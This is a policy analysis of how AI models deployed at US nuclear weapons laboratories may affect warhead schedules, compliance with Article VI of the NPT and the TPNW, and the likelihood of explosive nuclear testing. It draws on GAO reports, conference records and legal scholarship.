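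AI is more likely to affect the W93, because the laboratories had not finished defining its design in 2025 and most of the engineering is still ahead. Its official date hasn't changed yet: the earlier GAO review put the start of production in the mid-2030s, and Williams gave the same answer in April 2026. That range is broad enough that a gain of a year or two might not show, and NNSA's record gives it good reason not to promise an early finish. But if officials were confident that AI would halve the time needed to develop a weapon, one would expect the gain to appear first in the schedule of a warhead about to enter development.

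### Why the B61-13 was early

NNSA can point to one weapon that did arrive early, the B61-13, a more powerful variant of the B61-12 bomb meant for harder targets and large-area targets. Defense Daily's *First Production Unit of B61-13 Gravity Bomb Could Be Out This Month* reported that NNSA had planned the first production unit for fiscal 2026. The agency completed it in May 2025, almost a year ahead of schedule.

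Frontier models can't explain the B61-13's quick development, because o3 reached Los Alamos only in the month the first bomb was completed. Older machine learning might have helped, but NNSA official David Hoagland pointed to a simpler reason when he told senators that the agency was using existing B61 production lines. The new bomb could therefore draw on work from the B61-12's 13-year development.

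NNSA's budget also doesn't list the B61-13 among the warheads that drive demand for new pits. The bomb therefore avoided the slowest part of the production system as well as much of the design work. NNSA (2026) announced in September that Y-12 had finished the bomb's canned subassemblies, sealed components it supplies for each weapon, seven months early. The laboratories had frontier models by then, but the production lines also still had their earlier head start.

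For comparison, NNSA completed the W80-4's first canned subassembly 18 months early, in September 2025, but the first full warhead is still due in 2027. Finishing an important component early reduces the risk of a later delay, but so far it has not brought the warhead's schedule forward. Even a true claim about time saved on one task is therefore weak evidence of when the weapon will be ready.

### A worked example

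The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real warhead. Suppose a program takes 12 years, of which design and analysis take three, and AI makes that work three times faster. Design and analysis then take one year, and the program takes 10:

12 − 3 + (3 ÷ 3) = 10 years

Better AI doesn't help much beyond this point. If the work became 20 times faster, as the laboratories reportedly claim for their design calculations, the program would still take a little over nine years. Even perfect AI couldn't bring it below nine, because those nine years are spent on things the AI doesn't speed up. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and first used it to explain why adding processors speeds up a computer program less than people expect.

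The calculation assumes that nothing else is holding up the program. But the warhead can't be finished until both the design and engineering work and the pits are ready. If the factory can't supply enough pits until the end of year 12, AI saves no time, even though the designers finish two years early. If the pits are ready at the end of year 11, AI saves one year.

Real programs are more complicated than this example, which leaves out one way AI could save time. Designers sometimes design a part that the factory can't easily make, and the two sides then spend months sending drawings back and forth. The Department of Energy complains that this handoff is slow and wants AI to reduce the rework. If AI caught these problems early, it could shorten production engineering as well as design, and the total saving would be more than two years. NNSA has not yet published evidence of this from a warhead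 program.

The example also changes if the weapon is a quick variant of an existing one. Williams told Congress that NNSA's rapid capabilities team intends to demonstrate new weapons within two years and deliver them within another two. If design takes 18 months of such a four-year program, making it three times faster saves a year, or a quarter of the total, compared with a sixth in the 12-year case. It is unclear where these weapons would get their pits, but reusing existing ones would avoid the queue at Los Alamos and make design a much more important limit. The bottleneck would therefore be weakest for the small batches of special-purpose weapons that worry Mello.

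### AI in the factories

Critics can reply that the factories could use AI too, so their pace shouldn't be treated as fixed. Tri-Valley CAREs fears that managers who use AI to schedule and steer experiments would run more of them, move more dangerous material and process more work orders. An AI system built mainly for speed might overlook things that workers know about, such as old equipment, a shortage of trained staff or two jobs that shouldn't go on in the same area.

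This is a reasonable objection to the worked example, and the Genesis targets support it. If planning and paperwork took half as long, and if they are what holds up work in the plutonium building, Los Alamos could make more pits with the same equipment. But the causes of delay GAO identified were mostly physical or managerial. AI won't manufacture gloveboxes, and it is unlikely to do much to speed up a plant in South Carolina that needs nine more years of construction. Any early gains are likely to be modest and to come at Los Alamos, which already has a working production line.

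Working faster could also delay warhead programs. Los Alamos will be the country's only source of pits until 2035, so a serious accident there could cause a delay longer than the time AI had saved. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue that NNSA is already compromising safety and bypassing fiscal oversight to speed up pit production, which is meant to fix a problem that leading scientists say doesn't exist. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* examines how NNSA has reduced its federal workforce during its largest workload since the Cold War. AI could do some of the paperwork of the people who left, but fewer people would remain to check it.

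### More designs on the same schedule

AI could also change the arsenal without shortening any warhead program. In the worked example, the laboratories could keep the original three years for design and use the faster tools to study three warheads instead of one. The pits would still arrive in year 12, but officials would have more warheads to choose from, and advocates expect that choice to create demand for them.

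NNSA is already looking at more designs. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that the agency's 2027 request includes $499 million for rapid and advanced capabilities, up from $305 million the year before. A separate $100 million "futures program" suggests three new weapons: an air-delivered weapon, one called the WXX, and possibly a future submarine warhead. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill would authorize up to two new or modified nuclear weapons.

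Congress told NNSA to set up the rapid capabilities program, and officials justify the new weapons by pointing to Russia and China, so AI didn't cause this expansion. But a laboratory with several concepts to assess and a limited number of experienced designers could clearly use a model that can run simulations and compare the results. If AI is affecting warhead programs, the effect will probably show up in the number of designs that reach the Nuclear Weapons Council years before it shows up in a delivery date.

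## Does AI-assisted modernization breach Article VI?

Some governments consider warhead modernization a breach of Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whether or not AI speeds it up. The article commits parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Using AI to design a warhead probably doesn't breach that commitment by itself. A new warhead can be evidence that a government isn't serious about disarmament, but what the government does about negotiations matters more than whether it used AI.

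### The text and its origins

Article VI is one sentence long, and Roscini, in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI*, calls it perhaps the NPT's most ambiguous provision. Its parts are easier to judge separately:

- "Each of the Parties to the Treaty" makes the duty general. It binds Fiji as well as the United States, but no country outside the treaty.
- "Undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" is the action required. The sentence doesn't mention concluding them.
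- "Cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" is the first subject for negotiation and the only one with any deadline, though a vague one.
- "Nuclear disarmament" is the second subject and has no date.
- "A treaty on general and complete disarmament" is the third, and would cover conventional forces too. Only this goal has to take the form of a treaty. For the other two, "effective measures" are enough, which could include cuts that a country makes on its own.

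Article VI doesn't mention designing, improving or replacing a weapon, though its drafters had chances to be more specific. Christopher Ford's *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) describes how India and Egypt pressed in the 1960s for a treaty that tied nonproliferation to actual disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union refused, arguing that linking the two could mean achieving neither. In 1967 Mexico proposed a duty to pursue negotiations in good faith toward a list of specific goals, including an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons. The superpowers adopted the wording about good-faith negotiations without the list.

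Ford represented the Bush administration on nonproliferation when he wrote the article, so he was defending his government's record as well as interpreting a treaty. But the drafting history supports him on this point, because states that wanted Article VI to require particular steps asked for them and didn't get them.

### The International Court of Justice

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the use of nuclear weapons. The judges unanimously added that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. They held that Article VI requires states to achieve disarmament as well as negotiate for it.

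Ford rejects this. Advisory opinions don't bind states, and nobody had asked the judges about Article VI, so he treats their remark as an aside with little authority. He also thinks it makes no sense as a test of any one country's behavior. A government can't conclude a treaty alone, and it would be odd to find it in breach because its rival refused to negotiate.

The procedural objections reduce the opinion's weight, but a point on which every judge agreed is hard to dismiss. The objection about rivals is stronger. A defender of the court could answer that only the party that caused negotiations to fail breaches the duty to conclude them. This answer preserves the court's interpretation but brings it closer to Ford's, since someone still has to determine who acted in bad faith.

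In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had exploded 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, sought a binding ruling from the International Court of Justice. It filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The Marshall Islands argued, among other things, that Britain was violating Article VI by improving the quality of its nuclear forces and planning to keep them indefinitely.

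The Marshall Islands' cases against Britain, India and Pakistan raised a question close to the one critics now ask about Los Alamos, but the International Court of Justice never reached it. In October 2016 the court dismissed all three cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when they were filed. The Marshall Islands had criticized nuclear-armed states in general, but a majority of the judges thought it hadn't made these three governments aware that it was accusing them of breaking the law. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

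A similar case against the United States is unlikely because it withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. China, France and Russia don't accept that jurisdiction either. In 2017 Britain excluded disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four NPT nuclear-weapon states also consent. The same year, an American appeals court dismissed a separate Marshall Islands lawsuit, ruling that Article VI doesn't create a duty that US judges can enforce. The UN General Assembly could still ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on Article VI. Ford's objection that nobody had asked the court the question would not apply to that opinion.

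### A strict reading and a narrow one

The strict reading starts from the ICJ's opinion. Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues in his 2011 book *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the nuclear-weapon states have wrongly put nonproliferation ahead of disarmament and neglected their own obligations under the treaty. Lawyers who take this view can point out that an arms race can involve better weapons as well as more of them. They can add that a government negotiating in good faith doesn't spend decades working against the purpose of the negotiations, so a program to build better warheads is evidence of bad faith.

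The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, went further in the general debate at the April 2026 NPT Review Conference, describing modernization as a new arms race and therefore a clear violation of Article VI. Singapore and others asked nuclear-armed states not to "qualitatively enhance" their arsenals, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026). Reaching Critical Will campaigns for disarmament and is openly scornful of the nuclear-armed states, but its summary also reports that those states broadly asserted that they comply.

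On Ford's narrow reading, a state complies if it honestly tries to negotiate, even if the talks fail or never start because nobody else will join. Ford accepts the awkward consequence that a country could stay in a "spiraling arms race" and still comply, as long as it sought negotiations in good faith. A country that ended the race without seeking negotiations might technically not comply. He thinks ending the race would obviously be better, and suggests that doing so would remove it from the list of things to negotiate about.

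Ford also relies on the treaty's preamble, in which the parties hope to ease international tension "in order to facilitate" disarmament. He infers that better relations should come before disarmament. Britain took a similar position in 2026, promising to create the conditions for disarmament "when the security circumstances allow". Brazil replied that no political context is perfect and that political decisions can change the circumstances. Ford is right that the preamble puts easing tension before disarmament. But the nuclear-armed states cause much of the tension, so if they may wait for it to ease, they can postpone the duty by raising it.

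Ford's treatment of China shows that the two readings are closer than they look. In 2007 he wrote that China was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states still building up its strategic arsenal, and that this raised "serious" problems under Article VI. He also thinks that good faith has to be judged from conduct, and that actions showing bad faith should count against a country. By the same standard, a buildup can count against the United States. The two readings still differ on how much weight a buildup deserves and whether it could ever be enough alone to establish a breach.

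Other nuclear-armed states also seem to apply the strict reading more readily to others than to themselves. At the 2026 conference, Russia said that France's plan to enlarge its arsenal violated Article VI, and China condemned American modernization without mentioning its own.

### The promises of 2000 and 2010

At their 2000 conference to review the treaty, NPT members agreed by consensus on 13 "practical steps" toward disarmament. The steps include an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals and a smaller role for nuclear weapons in security policies, but none of them forbids modernization.

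The 2010 conference came closer. Its final document recognizes that non-nuclear states have "legitimate interests" in seeing the nuclear-weapon states constrain the qualitative improvement of their weapons and stop developing advanced new types. The United States joined that consensus. This is the most useful agreed text for anyone who objects to new American warheads, but recognizing an interest is much weaker than promising to act on it.

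Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later agreement among all the parties about what a treaty means counts when lawyers interpret it, and the legal weight of these documents depends on that rule. Ford argues that the 13 steps do not qualify because the 2000 document was labeled a report and offered steps to help implement Article VI, not define it. He accepts that taking the steps is evidence of good faith but denies that failing to take one proves a lack of it.

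Critics can fairly reply to Ford that the 2000 text connects the undertaking to eliminate arsenals with a goal to which all parties "are committed under article VI", which looks like a statement about what the article means. The 2010 sentence on qualitative improvement has no such link, so Ford's argument is stronger against that sentence, which matters most for warhead design.

Governments that want the promises kept also distinguish them from law. The Stockholm Initiative is a group that includes Germany, Japan, Canada and Sweden. In *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament* (2025), 14 of its members insist that the 2000 and 2010 commitments remain valid. They write that commitments "must be implemented" and obligations "must be met", which suggests that they see the two as different. Breaking a political commitment is still serious for a government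 that wants others to keep theirs.

### Is modernization itself a breach?

Replacing old parts to keep an existing warhead working is hard to call a breach on either reading. Article VI obliges the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate about their weapons without requiring them to let the weapons decay in the meantime.

New capabilities, such as the two that NNSA wants by 2028, are harder to defend. A strict reader of the 2010 text would count these plans against the United States. But a new weapon doesn't prove that a government won't negotiate. In the 1980s the Reagan administration deployed new missiles in Europe while it negotiated with Moscow, and in 1987 the two sides signed a treaty that eliminated them.

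Ford also defended new designs as a way to shrink the stockpile. He hoped that the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a design under study in 2007, would let the military keep fewer spares in case one type failed. Congress ended its funding and President Obama dropped the idea, so it was never tested. The principle is reasonable, since a new warhead that lets a country retire two old ones serves disarmament better than no new warhead. But the current program doesn't fit this defense well, because the number of American warheads may now rise, as Los Alamos director Thom Mason has acknowledged.

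New START, which had limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Pugwash (2026), an organization of scientists who work on disarmament, groups its loss with those of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. The expiry didn't breach Article VI, because New START had reached the end of its term. But it left the United States without its best evidence of good faith. In 2007 Ford could cite a series of negotiations since 1969 and more than 13,000 American weapons dismantled since 1988. An official defending the record today has to rely much more on offers of talks.

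The three largest nuclear powers give incompatible accounts of those offers. The United States told the 2026 conference that it had proposed talks with Russia and China on strategic stability and arms control. Russia answered that Washington had not engaged with Russian ideas for what should follow New START. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. China said it was open to dialogue but would not join any negotiations "aimed at curtailing" its national defense capabilities.

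The Americans also described Article VI as requiring good-faith negotiations "on arms control". As Reaching Critical Will points out, the article calls for negotiations on disarmament. A hotline agreement or an exchange of data would be arms control but wouldn't remove any warheads. In a 1969 case about the North Sea, the ICJ said that negotiations must be meaningful, and that they aren't when a side insists on its own position without considering any change to it. By that standard, the United States has a decent excuse for the lack of a treaty with China, but a weaker one with Russia, which had at least offered to keep the old limits for a while.

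Modernization alone is therefore probably not a breach. The stronger charge against the United States is that it is developing new kinds of warhead and may enlarge its stockpile, with little sign of negotiations to reduce it.

### Does AI change the answer?

Article VI doesn't regulate the tools physicists use to design warheads, so a warhead designed with OpenAI's o3 has the same legal status as one designed with punch cards. The article also sets no maximum speed for weapons programs, so if a state can lawfully replace an old warhead in 12 years, it can lawfully replace it in ten.

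Speed could still matter as evidence. The parties promised to seek an early end to the nuclear arms race, and a program meant to outpace rivals is hard to reconcile with that. NNSA administrator Brandon Williams's promise of a pace that enemies can't match would be more useful to a lawyer trying to prove bad faith than a complete record of what OpenAI's model did on Venado. The promise would be equally damaging whether Williams planned to keep it by using AI or by hiring more machinists.

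AI may matter more if it gives officials more proposals for the "advanced new types" that the 2010 document discourages. Governments study many concepts they never build, so a strict reader would object mainly when officials chose one and asked Congress to pay for it.

AI could also help the United States defend its modernization program against the charge that it breaches Article VI. If AI made it possible to design and certify replacement warheads quickly, the military might not need to keep so many spares in storage. This would update Ford's argument for the replacement warhead. The argument would be more convincing if factories could build replacements as quickly as laboratories could design and certify them. It would also need an official to promise the reductions, and neither Williams nor Mason has done so.

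Work on verification would be better evidence of good faith, because a government that used the laboratories' AI to help check a future treaty could say that it was preparing for negotiations. In its paper, the Stockholm Initiative supports using AI to detect treaty violations and to model disarmament, but it describes the management of new technologies as "not a direct implementation of article VI", only something that can support it.

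### Could a supplier break the law?

The NPT places duties on states, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot breach Article VI. If a court found that new warheads violated Article VI, the United States would be responsible, since NNSA is part of the government and decides what to build. Article I wouldn't apply to the companies either. It forbids nuclear-weapon states to help non-nuclear states get nuclear weapons, and it doesn't cover helping the United States with its own arsenal. As far as the NPT is concerned, the charge that a supplier is complicit is therefore moral rather than legal.

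The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) is much broader. Its members must give up nuclear weapons and may not in any way "assist, encourage or induce" anyone, including nuclear-armed states, to do something the treaty prohibits. A member government that gave Los Alamos an AI model for designing warheads would clearly be in breach.

The ban binds only the countries that have joined. The Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026) reports in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, a preview of the treaty's first review conference, that 75 countries had joined as of September 2026 and another 25 had signed but not ratified. The United States has not joined, so the ban does not apply to an American company helping an American laboratory in New Mexico.

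The TPNW might apply to a company's foreign offices. It requires each member to prevent and punish prohibited acts by people, or on territory, under its control. Ireland is a member and passed a law in 2019 to implement the treaty, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Dublin. An engineer there who knowingly adapted a model for warhead design could be in legal trouble. An engineer who improved a general model that Los Alamos later used for plutonium research would be a much harder case, because the treaty doesn't define assistance and the same work also serves civilian customers.

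Neither company has announced any weapons work in Ireland, so in practice the assistance ban may discourage companies from moving such work abroad.

TPNW members held their first review conference in New York from November 30 to December 4, 2026. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection. The conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration rejects the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence and expresses alarm at the modernization of arsenals. Jiji's account doesn't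 mention AI. The declaration creates no new legal duty for the United States, but about half the world's governments have now at least signed a treaty that would make the laboratories' main work illegal.

### Political strain without a breach

Members can lose faith in the NPT even if nobody has legally broken it. The treaty depends on its non-nuclear members believing that the five nuclear-weapon states won't keep their arsenals forever. Rwanda's delegate told the 2026 conference that disarmament keeps being deferred while arsenals grow and improve, and asked whether members were preserving the treaty or "hollowing it out".

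Ford thinks governments use the claim that America is violating Article VI as an excuse for not enforcing the rules against states that seek the bomb. Some probably do, but their complaint could still be valid.

The 2026 conference ended on May 22 without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to fail. The immediate cause was a passage faulting Iran, not modernization. The United States insisted on the passage and Iran refused to accept it, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. In 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear power plant it occupies, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East. This history doesn't give enough support for predicting that AI in the weapons laboratories will cause the next conference, due in 2031, to fail.

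Modernization did affect what the delegates were prepared to sign. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft of the outcome document with the fourth and last revision. Negotiators removed or weakened:

- criticism of countries that modernize or expand their arsenals
- a reference to a successor to New START
- the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely doesn't let anyone keep nuclear weapons indefinitely
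- language on low-yield and subcritical testing

The American delegate said his country had been ready to accept the final version. So even if Iran and the United States had settled their argument, non-nuclear states would have received a document without the first draft's criticism of modernization. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the lack of progress on the five nuclear-weapon states' resistance to serious disarmament talks.

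The document would still have reaffirmed the promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Those promises still stand despite the conference's failure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded members afterward that their legal obligations remain too. She warned the nuclear-weapon states that it was wrong to assume others would keep their nonproliferation promises if Article VI went unfulfilled.

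### What governments have said about AI

Governments' many discussions of AI and nuclear weapons have been almost entirely about command and control. On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution demanding that humans keep control over the systems states use to command their nuclear weapons, including those that contain AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out a launch decision by a machine. The resolution isn't binding, and none of its demands concerns the laboratories.

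The United Nations reported that 118 countries voted for the resolution in the committee that first approved it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) noted that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. Several of them had already promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, so they apparently objected more to the General Assembly's instructions than to the idea of human control.

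The discussion within the NPT has been similar. The Stockholm Initiative warns in its paper about AI in nuclear weapons systems and decision-making, and recommends that nuclear-weapon states keep humans in control of decisions on use. The paper doesn't mention warhead research. Alvira (2026), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, calls the treaty members' discussions of AI "vague and overarching" and suggests starting with something less sensitive, such as using AI to help international inspectors. Schiff and Ashtakala (2026), in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, also describe a debate centered on military uses such as command and control. At the 2026 conference, the African Group, the Non-Aligned Movement and several individual countries raised the risks of new technologies. The first draft of the outcome document included a passage on human control over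 nuclear weapons, but the final revision omitted it.

No government appears to have complained at these meetings about AI in warhead research, though governments probably knew about it, since the Los Alamos deployment was public by then. A country that considers every new warhead illegal gains little by also objecting to how physicists designed it. Launch decisions are also easier for diplomats to discuss than warhead design, because even the nuclear-armed states say they want humans to make them. Warhead design is secret, and the states that do it regard it as their own business.

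The preamble to the 2025 resolution includes a line, broader than the rest, stating that AI applications "related to nuclear weapons" should also help to reduce risk in support of disarmament. This is broad enough to cover the models at Los Alamos, and a government could cite it to ask how the laboratories' AI contributes to disarmament. The United States voted against the resolution and would have no legal duty to answer.

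## Does AI make explosive nuclear testing more or less likely?

Better simulation helps a country keep its warheads working without explosive tests, but it can also help the country develop new warheads despite a test ban. Arms control advocates and the weapons laboratories have argued since the 1990s about which effect matters more, and AI could strengthen both. For warheads the United States already has, AI probably makes a test slightly less likely, because it adds to confidence that is already high. New designs are the bigger risk, because physicists could use AI to design a warhead very different from any the country has tested, and someone may then want an explosive test to prove that it works.

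### What the test ban was for

Daryl Kimball explained in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT interpret the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) as banning any explosive test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Subcritical experiments, which shock plutonium with explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining reaction, remain legal. The United States conducts them about 1,000 feet under the Nevada desert, nuclear policy expert Jeffrey Lewis noted in Scientific American's *Resuming U.S. Nuclear Tests Is Reckless and Dangerous, One Expert Says*.

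The negotiators of the test ban treaty wrote in its preamble that ending tests would constrain the qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons and end the development of advanced new types. They had good reason to expect this, since most of the 1,030 American tests were done to see whether a new design would explode with the intended yield, as Kimball said in TWZ's *Experts Explain How Reviving Nuclear Weapons Tests Would Actually Happen*. China kept testing after the United States and Russia stopped because its designers were still perfecting a warhead small enough for a road-mobile missile, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*.

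A test ban should therefore limit the development of new warheads much more than it endangers the reliability of existing ones, but it limits new designs less as simulation improves.

The treaty has 188 signatories. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported in September that 179 states had ratified it. The treaty can't enter into force until nine more states ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but still blames the United States for the delay. For now, the largest nuclear powers observe voluntary moratoriums on testing, which any of them could end without breaking a treaty in force.

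### The bargain of the 1990s

In 1992 Congress suspended American nuclear tests for nine months and required a complete halt by September 30, 1996, if other countries had stopped by then. President Clinton made the halt his goal, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature six days before the deadline, according to Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019).

Anthropologist Hugh Gusterson recalls in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Tests Have Changed, but They Never Really Stopped* that the laboratories had fought a ban on explosive nuclear testing "tooth and nail". They worried about warhead reliability and how young designers would learn the job, and they saw the ban as a threat to their own existence.

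Victor Reis, the Energy Department official behind stockpile stewardship, needed far more computing than the laboratories had, so he persuaded a former colleague from the Pentagon's research agency to lead a supercomputing program, according to Gizmodo. Reuters Events' *Simulations help drive innovation, but real-world data still key for nuclear* says the department set up the program in 1995 to assure the arsenal's reliability while adhering to the test ban. The computers that now run OpenAI's model at Los Alamos descend from that program.

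Critics thought the government had paid too much. In 1997 the Los Alamos Study Group put the cost of stockpile stewardship at $4.5 billion a year, plus $1.5 billion for waste management. The Cold War average, in the same dollars and including waste, was $3.7 billion. Two years later, Greg Mello of that group, Andrew Lichterman and William Weida developed the argument in "The Stockpile Stewardship Charade", published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They saw stewardship as cover for designing new weapons, and complained that policymakers had heard no knowledgeable peer review of it. They wrote that most arms control groups tolerated the program to win support for the treaty. Lichterman and Jacqueline Cabasso wrote another critique, "A Faustian Bargain". In these critics' view, the laboratories had kept the ability to improve weapons, which the ban was supposed to take away.

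The Study Group saw no safety or reliability problem that should delay ratification, but warned that the program might create one by "gratuitously creating untested designs". That warning is still the best argument that better simulation could lead to a test.

Defenders answered that the program was for old warheads. APS (1996), the American Physical Society's newsletter, described the scientists' task as maintaining a smaller arsenal "without nuclear testing or new weapons types". Defenders also argued that paying for simulation and experiments made a return to testing less likely. If the laboratory directors lost confidence in an important warhead, they would have to say so, and the president would come under pressure to test. When Clinton attached "safeguards" to the treaty, he said he would be prepared to withdraw and test if officials could no longer certify a warhead type critical to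 deterrence.

The Senate rejected the treaty anyway in 1999, after a debate partly about whether the country could maintain its weapons without testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Arms controllers had accepted the program but did not get the ratification they wanted in return.

### What the next three decades showed

Defenders of stewardship have been right about testing so far. The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said that the head of NNSA and the three laboratory directors had certified for 25 consecutive years that there was no technical need to resume testing, according to a news report posted by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. Stewardship may not be the only reason, since public opposition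 and fear of what other countries would do also discouraged a test, but it did remove the best technical argument for testing.

The critics were largely right that laboratories could design new warheads without explosive testing, although it took longer than they feared. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How to Test a (New) Nuclear Bomb* reports that when NNSA was promoting the Reliable Replacement Warhead in the 2000s, its weapons chief, Thomas D'Agostino, told reporters that modern computing could solve complex modeling problems without underground tests. Congress, rather than the lack of testing, stopped that warhead, and Los Alamos is now designing the W93.

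Designers have been able to produce new warheads without explosive testing, but the lack of testing has given them good reason to stay close to old designs. NNSA has said, for example, that the W93's main nuclear components will draw on designs that the United States has already tested. Whether AI makes a test more likely depends mostly on whether it weakens designers' reason to stay close to those designs.

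### Old warheads

Bob Webster of Los Alamos told Vox that when he began working on nuclear tests in the 1980s, computing was "extremely primitive" and could not replace new data. His staff can now run calculations he "could only dream of" then. AI also makes it easier to run many simulations and search old test records. If physicists can show that an aging pit would still work under a wide range of conditions, laboratory directors have less reason to ask for a test.

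AI may do little to make explosive testing less likely, because U.S. nuclear weapons officials already say they don't need to test. In 2025 NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, told Congress "I would not advise testing" and expressed confidence in the experiments and simulations that replace it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*.

A better search of the archive could also show that a warhead has a smaller margin for error than its designers believed. Stanford scholar Herbert Lin told Scientific American that there is "no doubt" interesting material in the archive that nobody has found. Finding a fault is better than missing it, and the laboratories would normally respond by replacing a part or running other experiments. But an official who already wanted to test could cite the finding as a reason for an explosive test.

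### New designs

Suppose an AI system uses a simulation code to compare 10,000 warhead designs and picks the ten with the best predicted performance. Even if the code's errors cancel out across all 10,000, the top ten will tend to include designs whose performance it overestimates. This problem grows as the search widens, particularly if the system can propose shapes or materials that no designer has tried. A physicist should therefore trust the code's prediction for the top-ranked design less than its prediction for an ordinary one.

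Nuclear physicists have been badly wrong about new designs. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo test in the Marshall Islands to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. A study by Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that does a lot of military research, includes a history of such surprises. Modern simulation codes account for the lithium, but they may leave out something else.

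NNSA could respond to this doubt without a test, by rejecting the strange design or building in enough margin that a moderate error wouldn't matter. A team that must deliver a weapon within a few years will probably reuse tested components anyway, because it has little time for anything else. The risk is greater for a later program that has spent billions on a novel design before anyone asks for evidence that it works. NNSA's engineers could check the Aires Tide test vehicle by dropping it from a plane, but they can't run an equivalent test on a warhead.

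### Checking an AI prediction against old tests

Physicists already have a way to check a simulation without a new explosion. In simplified form, they:

1. model an old test, using the design and materials in the records
2. compare the simulated measurements with what instruments recorded at the time
3. improve the physics in the code where the two disagree
4. try the improved code on other tests that they didn't use to correct it

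The third step used to involve many adjustable numbers, which physicists tuned until the simulation matched a test. Modern codes have fewer of them. This matters for new designs because a code tuned to match old tests may fail on a weapon that differs even slightly from those tested.

The same checks work for AI, within limits. Suppose a neural network trained on the records of 900 tests predicted the yields of another 100 to within 5 percent. Physicists would have good reason to trust it on similar weapons, but the result would be weak evidence about a weapon unlike any of the thousand. A thousand tests is also a tiny dataset by machine learning standards, and many of them involved designs the country no longer uses.

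How much this matters depends on what the AI does. A model like OpenAI's o3 can write code, set up simulations and suggest designs while an ordinary physics code still predicts the yield. Experts can check that prediction as they would for a colleague's design. Checking is harder when a neural network replaces part of the physics calculation. A network trained on simulations can reproduce their mistakes, and its inner workings don't give a physicist a chain of reasoning to follow. Running the full calculation on the final design can catch errors the network introduced, but not mistakes in the full calculation itself.

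Laboratory scientists have said more about checking simulations than about checking AI. Padilla, an engineer who models the effects of nuclear weapons, said in a Los Alamos National Laboratory article that her team compares its conventional simulation results with simpler codes, experimental data and results from the other two weapons laboratories. Thom Mason wants AI results checked against experiments too, but he did not explain how staff would compare a warhead prediction with the old nuclear tests.

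Comparing results between laboratories works best when each laboratory reaches its results independently. Los Alamos and Livermore have competed for decades, so agreement between their physicists is stronger evidence than agreement between two people in one office. All three weapons laboratories already share a commercial model on Venado, and if they all rely on it, they could make the same mistake. A sensible precaution would be to have one laboratory review important designs without that model.

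AI may also help by showing physicists which experiments to do. *AI can help scientists get the nuclear data they need* (Hutterer, 2025) describes how Los Alamos scientists use AI to plan criticality experiments, which measure how nuclear material behaves near the point where a chain reaction can sustain itself. The data improve the simulations. Small experiments can't reproduce everything that happens in a nuclear explosion, but one chosen to resolve a particular doubt could remove the reason for a full test if the doubt concerns something it can measure.

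### Trump's call to resume testing

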